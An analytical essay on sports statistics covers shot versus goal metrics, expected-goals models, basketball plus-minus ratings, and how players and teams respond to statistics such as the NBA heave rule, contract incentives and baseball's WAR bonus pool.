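In *The Sport Journal*, Rob Found argues that analysts gave up on goals too readily. Using data from the ten seasons up to 2014–15, he compared how well each of 14 team statistics explained the share of available points a team won. Goal difference ranked first and shot difference sixth. He then applied the fitted equations to 2015–16. Of the two, only goal difference gave predictions that correlated significantly with the teams' results. The published test statistics imply correlations of about 0.55 for goal difference and 0.33 for shot difference, a gap that luck could easily produce with only 30 teams.

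The larger problem is that the test appears to use goals and shots from 2015–16 to explain results in that same season. A team's goal difference should match its results within a season, but it may include a good deal of luck that won't carry over to the next one.

By contrast, Kierans (2021), in *Isolation of Latent Player Shooting Ability in the National Hockey League*, reports that shot-based measures repeat better than goal-based ones in past NHL data and predict future success better. He adds that measures of shot quality explain much of the variation in results within a season but repeat less well than shot counts. Both positions can be right, since goals describe a finished season better and shot attempts can still forecast the next one better. A fair comparison uses each measure from one set of games to predict another set, as Brian Macdonald did in 2012 with odd-numbered and even-numbered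 games.

Other evidence is also mixed. Franks and colleagues found that hockey's plus-minus discriminates poorly between players because goals are so scarce. They also found Corsi slightly more stable and discriminating than Fenwick, which leaves out blocked shots, but cautioned that Fenwick might still predict results better. In Found's data, teams' shooting and save percentages over ten years differed by more than chance would explain. Some teams probably took better chances or had better goaltenders, which is a good argument against counting every attempt equally.

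If players differ in skill, adding skill to an xG model should improve its predictions, but the early attempts made little difference. In one of two that Noel describes, Dawson Sprigings and Asmae Toumi added each shooter's past shooting percentage and saw no improvement. In the other, Harry Shomer objected that shooting percentage ignores the difficulty of the shots, and used goals relative to xG over the previous two seasons instead. This made the model very slightly better at ranking shots but did not improve its probabilities.

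Noel's own model includes the goaltender as well as the shooter. It uses each one's past performance on all shots, on shots from the same part of the ice and on shots in similar situations, with recent shots counting for more. Noel trained it on five-on-five shots on goal up to the 2020 season and tested it on 2021 and 2022. It did between 1% and 5% better on every measure than a model that left out player skill.

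The largest gains came in the group with the most skilled players. For a random pair of one goal and one save from that group, the model without skill gave the goal the higher probability 72.4% of the time, and the model with skill did so 76.2% of the time. Some of this improvement may not come from skill, because the skill-adjusted model also received xG values from an earlier model trained on two more seasons of shots, and the comparison model did not. Noel concludes that skill affects whether a shot goes in, but that the quality of the chance matters far more.

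### Separating teammates in basketball

Basketball analysts have a harder problem of credit, since five players share the court and substitutions often keep the same groups together. *Regularised adjusted plus-minus*, or RAPM, is the standard method. Jacobs (2026), in *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era*, explains how it works. The analyst divides each game into stints, periods in which neither team makes a substitution, and looks for player ratings that add up to the margin in each stint. Ratings far from zero incur a penalty:

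minimise Σ possessions × (margin − sum of ratings)² + λ × Σ rating²

The margin is in points per 100 possessions, opponents' ratings count with a minus sign, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose Adams and Brown always play together, everyone else on the court is average, and their team outscores opponents by 10 points per 100 possessions. Ratings of 5 and 5 fit the results perfectly, and so do 10 and 0, or 30 and −20. Without a penalty, all these pairs are equally good solutions. Adding the penalty makes the ratings equal, because equal ratings have the smallest sum of squares for a given total. With 1,000 possessions and λ = 1,000, both players get 3.3.

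Now add 1,000 possessions that Adams plays without Brown, in which the team is 8 points better than its opponents.

| | Adams | Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Always together, with penalty | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Some time apart, no penalty | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Some time apart, with penalty | 5.2 | 2.4 |

The time Adams and Brown play apart provides the evidence for rating them differently. If two players were always on together, splitting the credit equally would be only an assumption, and a star would get the same rating as a teammate who contributed little. The penalty also lowers the pair's combined rating from 10.0 to 7.6 and shifts a little credit from Adams to Brown, which reduces the noise but underrates Adams.

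The ratings have wide margins of error even with a great deal of data. Jacobs watched 2,179 games from 1984–85 to 1995–96 and recorded every substitution, because the NBA kept no such records at the time. Michael Jordan was on the court for almost 80,000 of the logged possessions. His rating is +8.86 points per 100 possessions, with a 95% interval from 5.80 to 11.91. Magic Johnson's is +7.04, and the two intervals overlap heavily. Only about the top 15 players are clearly above average. Players with fewer than 500 possessions are all rated near zero, with intervals of nearly six points either way, so a rating of zero may mean that a player is average or there is hardly any evidence about him.

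Regularisation improves prediction. Zhou and Guan (2026), in *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics*, cite a 2010 test by Joe Sill on games he left out when fitting the ratings. Regularisation cut the typical error in the predicted margin from 12.01 points to 11.47, or about 4.5%. But Sill's predictions used the actual line-ups and number of possessions from those games. A forecast made before tip-off would also have to guess who would play and for how long.

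A good record in these tests doesn't show that a player will keep the same rating at a new club. Zhou and Guan cite research by labour economists who doubt that the method isolates individual productivity when teammates' skills complement each other. If a passer and a shooter make each other better, the model has to divide the extra points between them, and the division may not hold after one leaves. To test this, Zhou and Guan suggest fitting a model only to data from before a player changes teams, then comparing its forecast with what happens afterwards.

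### Why accurate predictions can produce bad ratings

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still rank players in the wrong order. This could happen in hockey, because the NHL's public data do not show whether a pass came before a shot. A shot is more likely to score after a pass across the ice, which forces the goaltender to move sideways.

Suppose two forwards each take 100 shots from the same spot. Clark shoots after passes across the ice, when an average player would score 20% of the time. Davies has to create his own chances, and an average player would score on 10% of them. Clark is an average finisher and scores 20 goals. Davies is 20% better than average and scores 12. Together they score 32 goals from 200 shots, so a model that uses only location gives every shot an xG of 0.16.

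| | Goals | xG from location only | GAX | GAX with passes included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | 20 | 16 | +4 | 0 |
| Davies | 12 | 16 | −4 | +2 |

The location model is perfectly calibrated, since 16% of the shots with an xG of 0.16 go in. But it makes the average finisher look eight goals better than the good one. The errors cancel across all shots but not within each player's shots, because each player keeps getting the same kind of chance.

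Testing the ratings on another season would not reveal the mistake. If Clark keeps the same teammates, he will beat his xG again next year, and his rating will look stable, discriminating and predictive. The rating would fail if another club signed him and nobody there could make those passes. Kierans obtained a private dataset that includes the puck's movement before each shot, and reports evidence that using this data removes the bias from estimates of shooting talent. Jamie Vardy's fall from fourth to 24th when an xG model had better information may have a similar explanation.

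Adding each forward's scoring record to the location model would make its predictions more accurate, but it would not fix the ratings, because a model used to measure skill has to leave out who is shooting.

### Better than counting, but better than a coach?

The case for these ratings depends on how they compare with what clubs would otherwise use, and the evidence that they beat raw counts is good. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues cite two soccer studies in which xG predicted future goals better than past goals did. In hockey, Sprigings and Toumi found in 2015 that xG predicted future goals better than both past goals and Corsi. Franks and colleagues increased both the discrimination and the stability of three-point percentage, an unreliable statistic, by pulling each season's figure towards the player's career average, more strongly when he had taken few shots.

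Bajons and Kook's defence of GAX is more modest. They accept that the number of shots is too small and that no statistical method can fix this. But GAX agrees closely with their corrected version, which they take as a sign that GAX may capture shooting skill adequately when the xG model behind it is well designed. On this view, the problem is less the rating itself than reading a single season's figure without a margin of error.

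There is much less evidence that ratings beat the unaided judgement of coaches and scouts. Kierans argues, plausibly, that an algorithm is more consistent than a person watching a player's technique, but consistency is only part of accuracy. Clubs publicly rank young players in each year's draft, and those rankings can be compared with the players' later careers, but Zhou and Guan explain why the results are hard to interpret. Early playing time depends partly on the opportunities a team gives, so a favoured player may get more chances to prove the scouts right. A model trained to predict draft order can also succeed by copying the biases in teams' past choices.

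Zhou and Guan's review covers 58 reports on the NBA, in seven areas that range from play on the court to injuries, drafting and contracts. They distinguish five kinds of claim, and judge for each area whether the evidence is developed, emerging or thin:

| Claim | What a study has to show | Developed | Emerging | Thin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | What happened | 4 areas | 3 | 0 |
| Prediction | What will happen in new data | 1 | 6 | 0 |
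| Cause | What would change under a different action | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Recommendation | Which of the possible actions is best | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Trial in use | Whether following the advice improved results | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The evidence is strongest for measurement and prediction, and even prediction is well developed only for play on the court. None of the studies followed a decision rule that an NBA team had used and compared it with a credible alternative. The review is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that ratings help clubs make better choices. Teams keep much of their work private, and Zhou and Guan did not aim to find every study. They settled the grades by discussion, without measuring how often they had first disagreed.

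They attribute the gap to information that a decision needs and a rating does not contain. They imagine two general managers considering a trade for the same player, with the same estimate of his contribution. One has a deep team that can cover his absences. The other has a team with a few stars and a payroll so high that league rules forbid the trade. The estimate puts the player ahead of the alternatives for both managers, but only the first can act on it, and only if the player's current club agrees. A more accurate rating would not help the second manager, but an estimate of how well two cheaper players could fill the same role might.

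Hindsight can also distort these tests. Injury reports change several times before a game, and details of a contract may come out only after the signing, so an analyst who replays an old decision with today's data can give the model facts that the club did not have. Zhou and Guan propose that teams record their options and the model's recommendation before each decision, whether or not they follow it. Such a log would allow a fair test of the forecasts, but it could not show how rejected trades would have worked out.

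## Rule changes and contracts: do players protect their numbers?

Tests on past seasons can't show whether players would have played differently if nobody had kept the statistics, but a rule change can if it alters what a statistic counts without changing the game itself. The NBA made such a change before the 2025–26 season for heaves, the very long shots players take as a quarter runs out.

In 2024–25, NBA players made 25 of the 640 heaves (3.9%) they attempted from about 36 feet or more in the last three seconds of the first three quarters, according to CBS Sports' *NBA to count missed end-of-quarter heaves as team field goals* (2025). With so little time left, a team risks almost nothing by trying. But a miss lowered the shooter's field-goal percentage, so many players held the ball or waited until just after the buzzer to shoot.

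Some players took far more heaves than others. Nikola Jokić took 25 of the 640, nearly twice as many as anyone else. Kevin Durant took nine in 17 seasons, according to Yardbarker's *New NBA 'heave' rule rewards stars who don't pad stats* (2025). The article also mentions Michael Lewis's 2009 account of Shane Battier protecting his shooting percentage. James Jones, the league's head of basketball operations, described the general attitude as "I know what you're doing, but I can't blame you."

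### The heave rule

Under the new rule, the league charges a missed heave to the team, not the player. According to the Associated Press' *NBA revises 'heave rule' stats for deep end-of-quarter shots*, the rule applies to shots taken from at least 36 feet, in the last three seconds of any of the first three quarters, on a play that began in the team's own half.

*Overcoming Misaligned Incentives*, by James Kemper and Noah Liptack (2026), used the change to test whether players had been protecting their percentages. It covers the seasons from 2015–16 to 2025–26, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Incentives matter, installment #1637*. Players heaved on 58% of their opportunities before the change and 94% after it. The reluctant players had mostly been efficient shooters and players in the last year of a contract, who had the most to lose from a lower percentage. After the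 change, the gap between efficient and inefficient shooters in how often they heaved shrank sharply.

Heaves might have become more popular that season anyway. To allow for this, Kemper and Liptack use the fourth quarter, in which a miss still counts against the shooter, as a comparison:

effect of the rule = change in heave rate in quarters 1–3 − change in heave rate in quarter 4

For example, if the rate had risen by 36 percentage points in the first three quarters and by 4 in the fourth, the estimated effect would be 32 points. The abstract describes the effect as sharp and immediate but gives no figure for it.

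At the end of a game, unlike the end of a quarter, a team that is ahead has no reason to shoot, and a team that trails by three will shoot regardless of the effect on anyone's shooting percentage. The method still works despite these differences if the two heave rates would have moved in parallel without the rule. A harder problem is that the rule came with publicity and coaching. According to the Denver sports site DNVR, Toronto's coach, Darko Rajaković, told his players in training camp that heaves had risen by 44% when the G League, the NBA's minor league, tried the rule. Some of the increase may therefore come from encouragement, though that would not explain why efficient shooters had been more reluctant to heave before the rule.

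The league's counts show an even larger increase. Players attempted 151 heaves through November of the 2024–25 season and 294 through November of the next, a rise of 95%. If they had only gone from shooting on 58% of opportunities to shooting on 94%, attempts would have risen by 62%. Players may now be creating opportunities they used to let pass. Oklahoma City's coach, Mark Daigneault, told DNVR that many were taking illegal extra steps to get these shots off. Another possible reason for the gap is that the heave rate in 2024–25 may have been below the average for the previous ten years.

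Heaves produce very few points. If the 640 heaves of 2024–25 were 58% of the opportunities, there were about 1,100 opportunities, and a rate of 94% would add about 400 heaves. If players made 3.9% of them, they would add about 47 points, or about one and a half points per team over an 82-game season. Players therefore hardly hurt their teams by protecting their percentages. The heave rule is good evidence that professionals respond to a small personal penalty, but it doesn't show what they would do if protecting a number meant losing games.

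The basketball commentator Zach Lowe defended the old rule, complaining that the change lets selfish players off. He had liked seeing who would accept a worse percentage to help the team. A club could also have used heaves to judge a player's priorities. Now that nearly everyone shoots, heaves reveal much less about character, though they may still be a better guide than what players say about themselves. Garrett Temple of Toronto told DNVR that he always took his heaves, but his record shows five in 16 seasons.

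### What a missed heave costs the shooter

Shooting percentage is a plain count, not a learned evaluator, so the heave rule is not direct evidence that players game model-based ratings. An expected-value rating would also have given players much less reason to hold the ball.

If a player who has made 300 of 800 three-pointers (37.5%) then misses 20 heaves, his percentage under the old rule falls to 300/820, or 36.6%. To shoot 37.5% on 820 attempts, he would need 7.5 more baskets, worth 22.5 points. In an expected-value rating, a shot with a 4% chance is worth 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 points, so 20 misses subtract 2.4 points. The percentage makes the misses look more than nine times as damaging because it counts a missed 60-foot shot the same as a miss on one of his usual three-pointers.

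| Result of the 20 heaves | Percentage, old rule | Percentage, new rule | Points above expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None taken | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 |
| All missed | 36.6% | 37.5% | −2.4 |
| One made, 19 missed | 36.7% | 37.6% | +0.6 |

Even a player who makes one of the 20 shots, slightly more than average, lowers his shooting percentage under the old rule. The expected-value rating adds 2.88 points for a basket and subtracts 0.12 for a miss, so a player who makes 4% of these shots breaks even on average.

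Breaking even still gives him no positive reason to shoot. An action-value rating would, because it also scores the decision. If players heave 58% of the time and otherwise score nothing, a value function that accounts for the clock and the player's position should value the situation at 0.58 × 0.12, or about 0.07 points. Heaving raises this to 0.12 and holding the ball lowers it to zero, so the rating would add 0.05 points on average for a player who shoots and subtract 0.07 for one who doesn't. With a heave rate of 94%, the deduction for holding the ball would rise to about 0.11.

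The new rule has its own flaw, because a heave that goes in still counts for the player. Heaves can now raise his shooting percentage but can't lower it. CBS Sports (2025) reported that the former player Richard Jefferson called the change "cowardly" for this reason. The average effect is tiny, about 0.06 percentage points for the 20 heaves in the example. The 36-foot boundary may create a more awkward problem. A player with time to dribble to 30 feet would have a better chance of scoring from there, but a miss would count against him, whereas a miss from 37 feet would not. Hockey players have a similar incentive to shoot too soon under Corsi, which counts every attempt in their favour, and critics have accused some of shooting just to raise it.

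A club could have solved the problem privately by leaving heaves out of its own figures. But its players also care about how other clubs will see them when their contracts end, and Bleacher Report writes that contracts often include incentives based on field-goal or three-point percentage. Each shot matters more when a player is close to a target. Ochai Agbaji of Toronto, who attempted no heaves in 2024–25, went into the last game of the season as a 40% three-point shooter, made two of eight, and finished at 39.9%.

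### Round numbers

Players also care about totals that make no difference to their pay. Lusher, He and Fick (2018), in *Are professional basketball players reference-dependent?*, examined 718,536 individual performances from the 1986 to 2015 NBA seasons. The number of performances at each points total jumps at 10, 20, 30 and 40 points, whereas it would change smoothly if players ignored round numbers. Players with at least ten points and ten assists were also nearly twice as likely to finish with ten rebounds as with eleven. Reaching ten in all three is a "triple-double", which commentators often mention. Draymond Green finished one assist short of a triple-double in January 2016, and said afterwards that his team should have lost because "I was chasing a triple-double".

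Free throws show part of how players reach these totals. They are undefended and always taken from 15 feet, so accuracy should not depend on how many points the shooter already has. Players with 39 points made 86.2% of their free throws, compared with 80.9% for players with 40, but that gap is imprecise, with a standard error of 3.1 percentage points. Lusher and colleagues also compared players with themselves, combining the free throws that would bring a player to 20, 30, 40 or 50 points, and found that accuracy improved by only 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points.

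Ordinary shots changed even less. Players close to a round number did not take noticeably more of them. They shot from about an inch closer to the basket, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once Lusher and colleagues accounted for the player, the game and the quarter.

Making more free throws helps the team, so players who concentrate harder at 39 points are not gaming the statistic. Green's account of his own game is a better example of gaming, because he put the triple-double ahead of winning. The bunching in points came mainly from games decided by 15 or more points and, late in the season, from players whose teams had lost at least a third of their games. In both situations, as with the heaves, players can chase a total with little risk to the team's chances.

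The bunching was also stronger in home games, and Lusher and colleagues suggest that players want to impress their own fans. Scorekeepers almost certainly didn't cause the bunching in points, but some of the jump at ten rebounds may come from their habit of nudging home players into double figures.

Experience and higher stakes have not removed the habit. Nearly all the bunching in points comes from the seasons after 1999. Lusher and colleagues link this to the league's growing audience but do not test that explanation separately.

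### The end of a contract

A player whose contract is about to expire has more to gain from looking good, and in Kemper and Liptack's data, players in contract years were among the most reluctant to heave. Research on whether players perform better in a contract year, or ease off after signing a new contract, is mixed, and the results depend partly on the measure of performance.

Opponents react to what a player does on the court, which can distort measures of performance, so Ngo and Roberts (2021), in *There is no 'I' in team*, looked instead at how often players missed games through injury and how long they took to return. Their data cover 1,978 NBA players and 8,454 injuries between 1991 and 2013. In the last three months of a contract, the average player's probability of missing a game through injury fell by 0.06 percentage points, and players who did miss games came back 22 days sooner.

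Ngo and Roberts conclude that players hide injuries or return too early because they need to earn another contract. Their example is Patty Mills, who played most of the last season of his San Antonio contract with a torn rotator cuff in his shoulder, then signed for three more years and $12 million and had surgery. Elite players, who can count on another contract, instead missed more games as their contracts ran out.

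The difference between elite and ordinary players fits this explanation well, but the size of the effect is a reason for some caution. A fall of 0.06 percentage points is larger than the average injury rate in the data, and an injury rate cannot fall below zero. Clubs also influence who plays, and a club that does not expect to keep a player has less reason to protect his long-term health. That could produce the same pattern among ordinary players even if they were not hiding anything.

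Unlike the heaves, this behaviour appears to make teams lose more games. Ngo and Roberts estimate that a team's probability of winning falls by more than 2.6% for each additional player in the last three months of a contract. They attribute the drop to ordinary players who return before they are fit and elite players who stay out too long. If weaker teams have more expiring contracts, that could also explain part of the association. Ngo and Roberts suggest that clubs stagger contract end dates or pay bonuses for team results.

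These players are protecting their careers, not a particular rating. Still, their behaviour could distort ratings, because a model fitted to a player's last months under contract may learn from games he played injured and underestimate what he can do when healthy.

### Baseball's bonus pool

In baseball, some players' pay depends partly on a model-based rating. Players in their first few major-league seasons usually earn close to the minimum salary because they cannot yet take a pay dispute to arbitration. Since 2022, the league has shared $50 million a year among the best of them, partly according to *wins above replacement*, or WAR. This rating estimates how many more wins a player adds than a readily available substitute would. It combines batting, fielding, baserunning and pitching, using many values that analysts estimate from past games. WAR is therefore closer to a learned evaluator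 than a shooting percentage is, although much of it is counting and fixed adjustments.

The pool first pays fixed sums for awards. According to theScore's *2025 MLB Pre-Arbitration Bonus Pool List*, a player receives $2.5 million for being voted Most Valuable Player or winning the Cy Young Award for the best pitcher, and smaller amounts for lower places. A player can collect only one award bonus a year. A formula then divides the remaining money among the top 100 eligible players by "Joint WAR", a version of WAR that the league and the players' union agreed on. *MLB distributes first bonuses through Pre-Arb Pool Program* notes that Joint WAR uses separate calculations for hitters and pitchers.

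A player's rating can earn him more than his salary. Pittsburgh's Paul Skenes won the Cy Young Award in 2025 and received a record $3,436,343 from the pre-arbitration bonus pool, according to Fox Sports' *Paul Skenes receives record $3.4 million in pre-arbitration bonus pool*. Of that, $2.5 million was for the award and the remaining $936,343 was for his WAR, which was more than his $875,000 salary. The year before, he received $652,057 for WAR and $1.5 million for an award, CBS Sports' *Bobby Witt Jr., Paul Skenes, Gunnar Henderson earn largest bonuses* reports.

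The owners had wanted to go much further. In 2021 they proposed replacing salary arbitration with a formula based on the WAR figures of the website FanGraphs. One players' agent gave the plan "zero chance", according to theScore's *MLB proposes replacing arbitration with WAR-based pay*. *MLB's new proposal to MLBPA addresses 4 core economic issues* reported during the 2022 negotiations that FanGraphs and Baseball-Reference, another website that publishes WAR, worried about their ratings being used to set pay. The league then proposed a committee with three members from each side to develop a rating that both sides could accept.

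The pool's future was unsettled in late 2026 because the agreement that created it was due to expire on December 1, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) expected the owners to lock the players out. Both sides had proposed to enlarge the pool. The union asked for $180 million a year, according to Heavy's *MLBPA Reveals Key Details of Potentially New CBA After Lock Out Concerns*. MLB offered a 30% increase, to $65 million, as part of a plan that included a salary cap from 2028. The 2026 bonuses in ESPN's July article *Pete Crow-Armstrong leads 2026 MLB pre-arbitration bonus pool list* (2026) were projections.

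FanGraphs' *The Pre-Arb Bonus Pool Is A Success* praises the pool for reaching so many players. In 2025, 101 players received bonuses, with at least one on each of the 30 teams. This praise is a judgement about fairness, and the payments don't show whether anyone played differently to earn a bonus. Researchers could test this by comparing young players before and after 2022 with older players, who were never eligible, much as Kemper and Liptack compared the early quarters with the fourth.

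Such a study might start with injuries. A basketball player knows what a missed heave does to his shooting percentage, but a baseball player can hardly work out during a game which choice will add most to his WAR. He does know that he adds none while he sits out. An injured player who is still better than replacement level gains WAR by playing, even if a healthy teammate on the bench would do better.

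## League-wide trends: what changed once teams used the ratings

A player who protects his own percentage hardly affects anyone else's, but when most of a league acts on the same numbers, the game can change, and so can the data the models learn from. Basketball teams now take far more three-pointers than before, soccer teams take fewer long shots, and NHL teams' Corsi shares have moved closer together. Teams may have learned to play better, or they may have tried to improve a number at the expense of results. Something else, such as the players' skill, may also have changed. These explanations are hard to tell apart because every team encountered the new ideas at about the same time, so researchers have no comparison like the one the fourth quarter gave them for the heave rule.

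### Three-pointers in basketball

NBA teams attempted 38,748 three-pointers in 2004–05 and 71,340 in 2017–18, according to *Yearly League Totals and Per 100 Possessions Data Added to Basketball-Reference* (Bonilla, 2019). Games have also become faster, so threes' share of all shots is a better measure than their total. In the play-by-play records used by *HoopMind* (2026), that share rose from 18.7% to 39.5%, while the share of mid-range shots fell from 35.6% to 11.2%. *Efficient Frontier Optimization of NBA Shot Selection Using Markov Reward Processes* (Duma and Benaharon, 2026), with data through 2025–26, reports a latest share of 41.5% for threes.

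Simple arithmetic supports the change. Beyond about four feet from the basket, players make between 30% and 40% of their shots from almost any distance, as WBUR (2025) explained, but the long ones are worth three points. Players made 39.4% of their shots between the area under the basket and the three-point line, or 0.79 points per shot, according to *On Optimal Offensive Strategies in Basketball* (2015). A three-point shot made 35% of the time yields 1.05 points. *The Anatomy of the Three-Point Shot* (2016) compared shots from just inside and just outside the line and found no statistical difference in accuracy, so a player who stepped back a foot scored 50% more points per shot on average.

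Three-point accuracy hardly changed as teams took more threes. Teams made 35.8% of 16.9 attempts per game in 2006–07 and 35.0% of 22.4 in 2014–15, according to the Star Tribune's *Bombs away*. In 2023–24 they made 36.9% outside the last minutes of close games, according to *HoopMind*. Williams and colleagues also found fairly steady percentages in each region of the court after the shift away from mid-range shots began in 2012–13. If teams had simply been following a fashion, accuracy should have dropped as they ran out of good chances. Better shooters probably made up for the harder chances. That is partly a separate explanation for the steady accuracy, but clubs that wanted more threes also had a reason to hire and train players who could make them.

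In early December 2025, the NBA was on pace for a record 115.7 points per 100 possessions. The Ringer's *The NBA Has Entered a Golden Age of Buckets* (2025) attributes this to better shooters and better shot selection. The scoring rate alone can't show how much each contributed, and weaker defending could also be a factor. But such a high rate would be surprising if teams had been harming themselves by chasing threes.

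#### Have the returns converged?

The average three-point attempt used to be worth more than the average two. Counting the free throws that follow fouls, the two is now worth 0.087 points more, according to research described by Syracuse University (2024). This difference in averages doesn't by itself show that teams should go back to shooting twos.

Teams now take a different mix of twos, so the average value of a two doesn't show whether they should take fewer threes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shot at the rim is worth 1.3 points and a mid-range shot 0.8. A team that takes equal numbers of each averages 1.05 points per two. If it replaces most of its mid-range shots with threes, so that three-quarters of its remaining twos are at the rim, the average rises to 1.175, although no shot has become easier. If the team then gave up a three, it might get a mid-range shot in return.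 The decision depends on the value of one more shot of each kind, which the averages don't measure.

Threes also make twos easier. Defenders who have to guard shooters 24 feet away leave more room near the basket. The Ringer describes the reverse in Orlando, whose opponents crowd the basket because they don't fear the team's jump shots. Threes may therefore account for some of the value of today's twos.

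Duma and Benaharon tried to calculate the best mix. They treat a possession as a series of states, such as a missed corner three or an offensive rebound, and estimate from play-by-play data how often each state leads to each other one. This lets them count what happens after a miss. Teams recover 39% of their own misses at the rim but only 26% of missed threes, which makes a shot at the rim more valuable than its accuracy alone suggests. They then choose the mix that maximises

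expected points − λ₁ × variance − λ₂ × response cost

Variance here means how much the return from each kind of shot changes between games. The response cost estimates how strongly a team's scoring pattern shifts after a timeout, when opponents can adjust. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts. For fast breaks, the analysis kept the mix that teams actually used.

| Share of shots | At the rim | Other twos | Corner threes | Other threes |
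|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 34.0% | 25.5% | 10.3% | 30.1% |
| Recommended | 43.1% | 21.6% | 9.5% | 25.8% |

The recommended share of threes is about 35%, against an actual 40%, and Duma and Benaharon conclude that the league now takes slightly too many. But the calculation assumes that players would stay equally accurate if they took a quarter more shots at the rim, and defenders would presumably adjust to make those shots harder.

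The penalty for variance is also debatable. Goldman and Rao, in *Live by the Three, Die by the Three?*, argue that a team should maximise its points when many possessions are left. Near the end, it should take more risk if it is behind and avoid risk if it is ahead. Houston missed 27 threes in a row in the deciding game of the 2018 Western Conference Finals, but one bad game is a poor reason to abandon a strategy that scores more on average. An earlier forecast, which also weighed points against variance, put the equilibrium at 38%. The league passed that in 2019. Teams may have overshot, or shooters may have improved more than the forecast allowed for.

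#### When a good sign becomes an instruction

Seth Partnow gave the best-known warning about this trend in an essay for Vice during the 2015–16 season. He argued that threes and shots at the rim are signs of a good offence, but that a team can take many of them without having one. Houston and Philadelphia took unusually large shares of their shots from those two areas, yet in five of their six combined seasons since 2013–14, they shot worse than their shot locations predicted. Partnow noticed Houston players taking off-balance threes or forcing shots through a crowd at the rim, which a location model counts as good shots.

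Two teams are not much evidence. Partnow attributes much of Philadelphia's trouble to a deliberately weak squad, and expected percentages based on an average shooter will always overestimate how well bad shooters will do. His general point, that the best shot depends on who is available to take it, has held up. The Los Angeles Lakers and Boston, for example, have not blindly maximised threes. In 2025–26, the Lakers ranked 25th in threes made but were on pace for the best two-point shooting of any team since 2013–14. Boston still took threes at the highest rate in the league, but its two-point jump shots rose from 9.5 to 15.8 per game in a year, mostly because Jaylen Brown took on more of the offence and more than doubled his own.

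On balance, the evidence favours the view that teams learned. They found an undervalued shot and kept taking it until most of the advantage was gone. They may have continued a little too long, but nobody has shown that this lost them many points.

### Long shots in soccer

*Leaving Goals on the Pitch* (Van Roy, Robberechts and colleagues, 2021) reports that Premier League teams took about 20% fewer shots from outside the penalty area in 2018/19 than in 2013/14, while the total number of shots fell only slightly. FourFourTwo's *Is anyone really that annoyed by expected goals?* states that average shot distance has fallen every season since expected goals appeared in 2012, but gives no figures.

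Van Roy and colleagues attribute the decline in long shots to xG, which showed teams how rarely such shots go in. The timing fits, but coaches who prefer patient passing would also reduce long shots, as would defences that leave less room in front of the penalty area.

It is also not obvious which number a team would be trying to improve. A speculative shot worth 0.03 xG raises the team's total xG by 0.03 and, on average, leaves an ordinary finisher's goals above expectation (GAX) unchanged. It lowers only the average xG per shot. A team trying to inflate its total xG would therefore shoot more often, but teams shot less often. The likelier mistake is to treat xG as a measure of whether a player should have shot. It compares a shot only with other shots, so it doesn't show whether a player 25 yards from goal would have done better to pass.

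#### What happens if nobody shoots

Seven frequent long-range shooters, among them Kevin De Bruyne and Harry Kane, took 416 shots from distance over two seasons and scored from 6.5% of them. The same players touched the ball 4,455 times in that area without shooting, and their teams later scored in 2.1% of those possessions. The comparison overstates the advantage of shooting, because players shoot when they can see the goal and pass when someone is in the way.

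Van Roy and colleagues built a model of each team to examine the choice more carefully. They divided the attacking half of the pitch into a grid of 22 by 17 zones and treated the defensive half as a single additional zone. They used two seasons of data to estimate how often the team shoots from each zone, how often it tries to move the ball to each other zone, and how often each attempt succeeds. The data do not record where a failed pass was meant to go, so they used another model to estimate the intended target.

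The shooting frequencies are the team's policy, which an analyst can alter. Suppose that from a certain zone a team shoots 20% of the time, passes to zone A 30% of the time and passes to zone B 50% of the time. Raising the shooting frequency by half takes it to 30%. The two passes shrink in proportion, to about 26% and 44%. The model then recalculates how often the ball will reach every zone, and estimates

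goals in a season = Σ (expected shots from a zone × probability of scoring from it)

To find the expected number of visits, let Q be the table of probabilities that the ball moves from one zone to another without the possession ending. Then Q² gives the probabilities after two moves, Q³ after three, and so on. Adding them all up gives the visits:

N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

where I counts the zone in which the possession starts. More shots also means worse shots, so Van Roy and colleagues gave the additional ones a lower chance of scoring, based on the below-average shots that players already take from the same zone.

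With these allowances, most teams would still have gained by shooting more from distance. When the teams shown had the ball at the edge of the area directly in front of goal, they had only a 5% to 10% chance of producing a better shot later in the possession. Shooting 20% more often from the zones where shooting beat passing would usually have gained a team about one goal a season. But Liverpool, Newcastle and Burnley would have gained nothing or lost goals by shooting more from every long-range zone.

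One goal is worth roughly one point in the table, which can decide who is relegated. But the model's estimates of how many goals teams scored were off by about 11% on average, or six goals for a typical team. Much of that error should cancel when the same model compares two policies, though nobody can be sure how much. The model also uses only the ball's location, so it treats a player with a clear view the same as one with his back to goal and two defenders behind him. Some of the long shots it recommends may therefore not be available. However, it also leaves out rebounds, and including them would make shooting look better.

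Even if the recommendation is right, the 20% fall in long shots did little damage, since a gain of one goal is about 2% of an average team's total. When a team's mix of shots is close to the best one, moderate changes in either direction have little effect on scoring. The soccer evidence is consistent with teams having learned a useful lesson and perhaps applied it too widely.

### Corsi in hockey

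Corsi became popular because it forecast teams' future goals well, but teams' Corsi shares then became more similar. When analysts first took up Corsi, fewer than half of the NHL's teams had a score-adjusted share within two percentage points of 50%. By late 2017, 19 of the 31 teams were in that range.

During the 2015–16 season, Sports Illustrated's *The X factors in NHL analytics* reported that Corsi had also become less closely related to results. The article compared each team's share of shot attempts with its points per game and found that, for the first time in eight seasons, the relationship was not statistically significant at the 5% level. It suggested an explanation based on the investor George Soros's argument that people's theories about a market change how the market behaves. Analysts had discovered the link between shot attempts and winning when nobody in the league was trying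 to raise shot attempts. Once clubs used Corsi to choose players and coached them to improve it, the link might weaken.

It might, but simple arithmetic produces the same result without anyone changing how they play. Suppose a team's results are the sum of its strength and its luck, and that Corsi measures strength perfectly. The correlation between Corsi and results is then

correlation = S / √(S² + L²)

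where S is the spread (standard deviation) of strength between teams and L is the spread of luck. If the two are equal, the correlation is 1/√2, or 0.71. Now let the weak teams catch up until S is half as large. The correlation falls to 0.5/√1.25, or 0.45. Corsi is still a perfect measure of strength in this league, and every extra shot attempt is worth as much as before. Luck simply decides more of the table.

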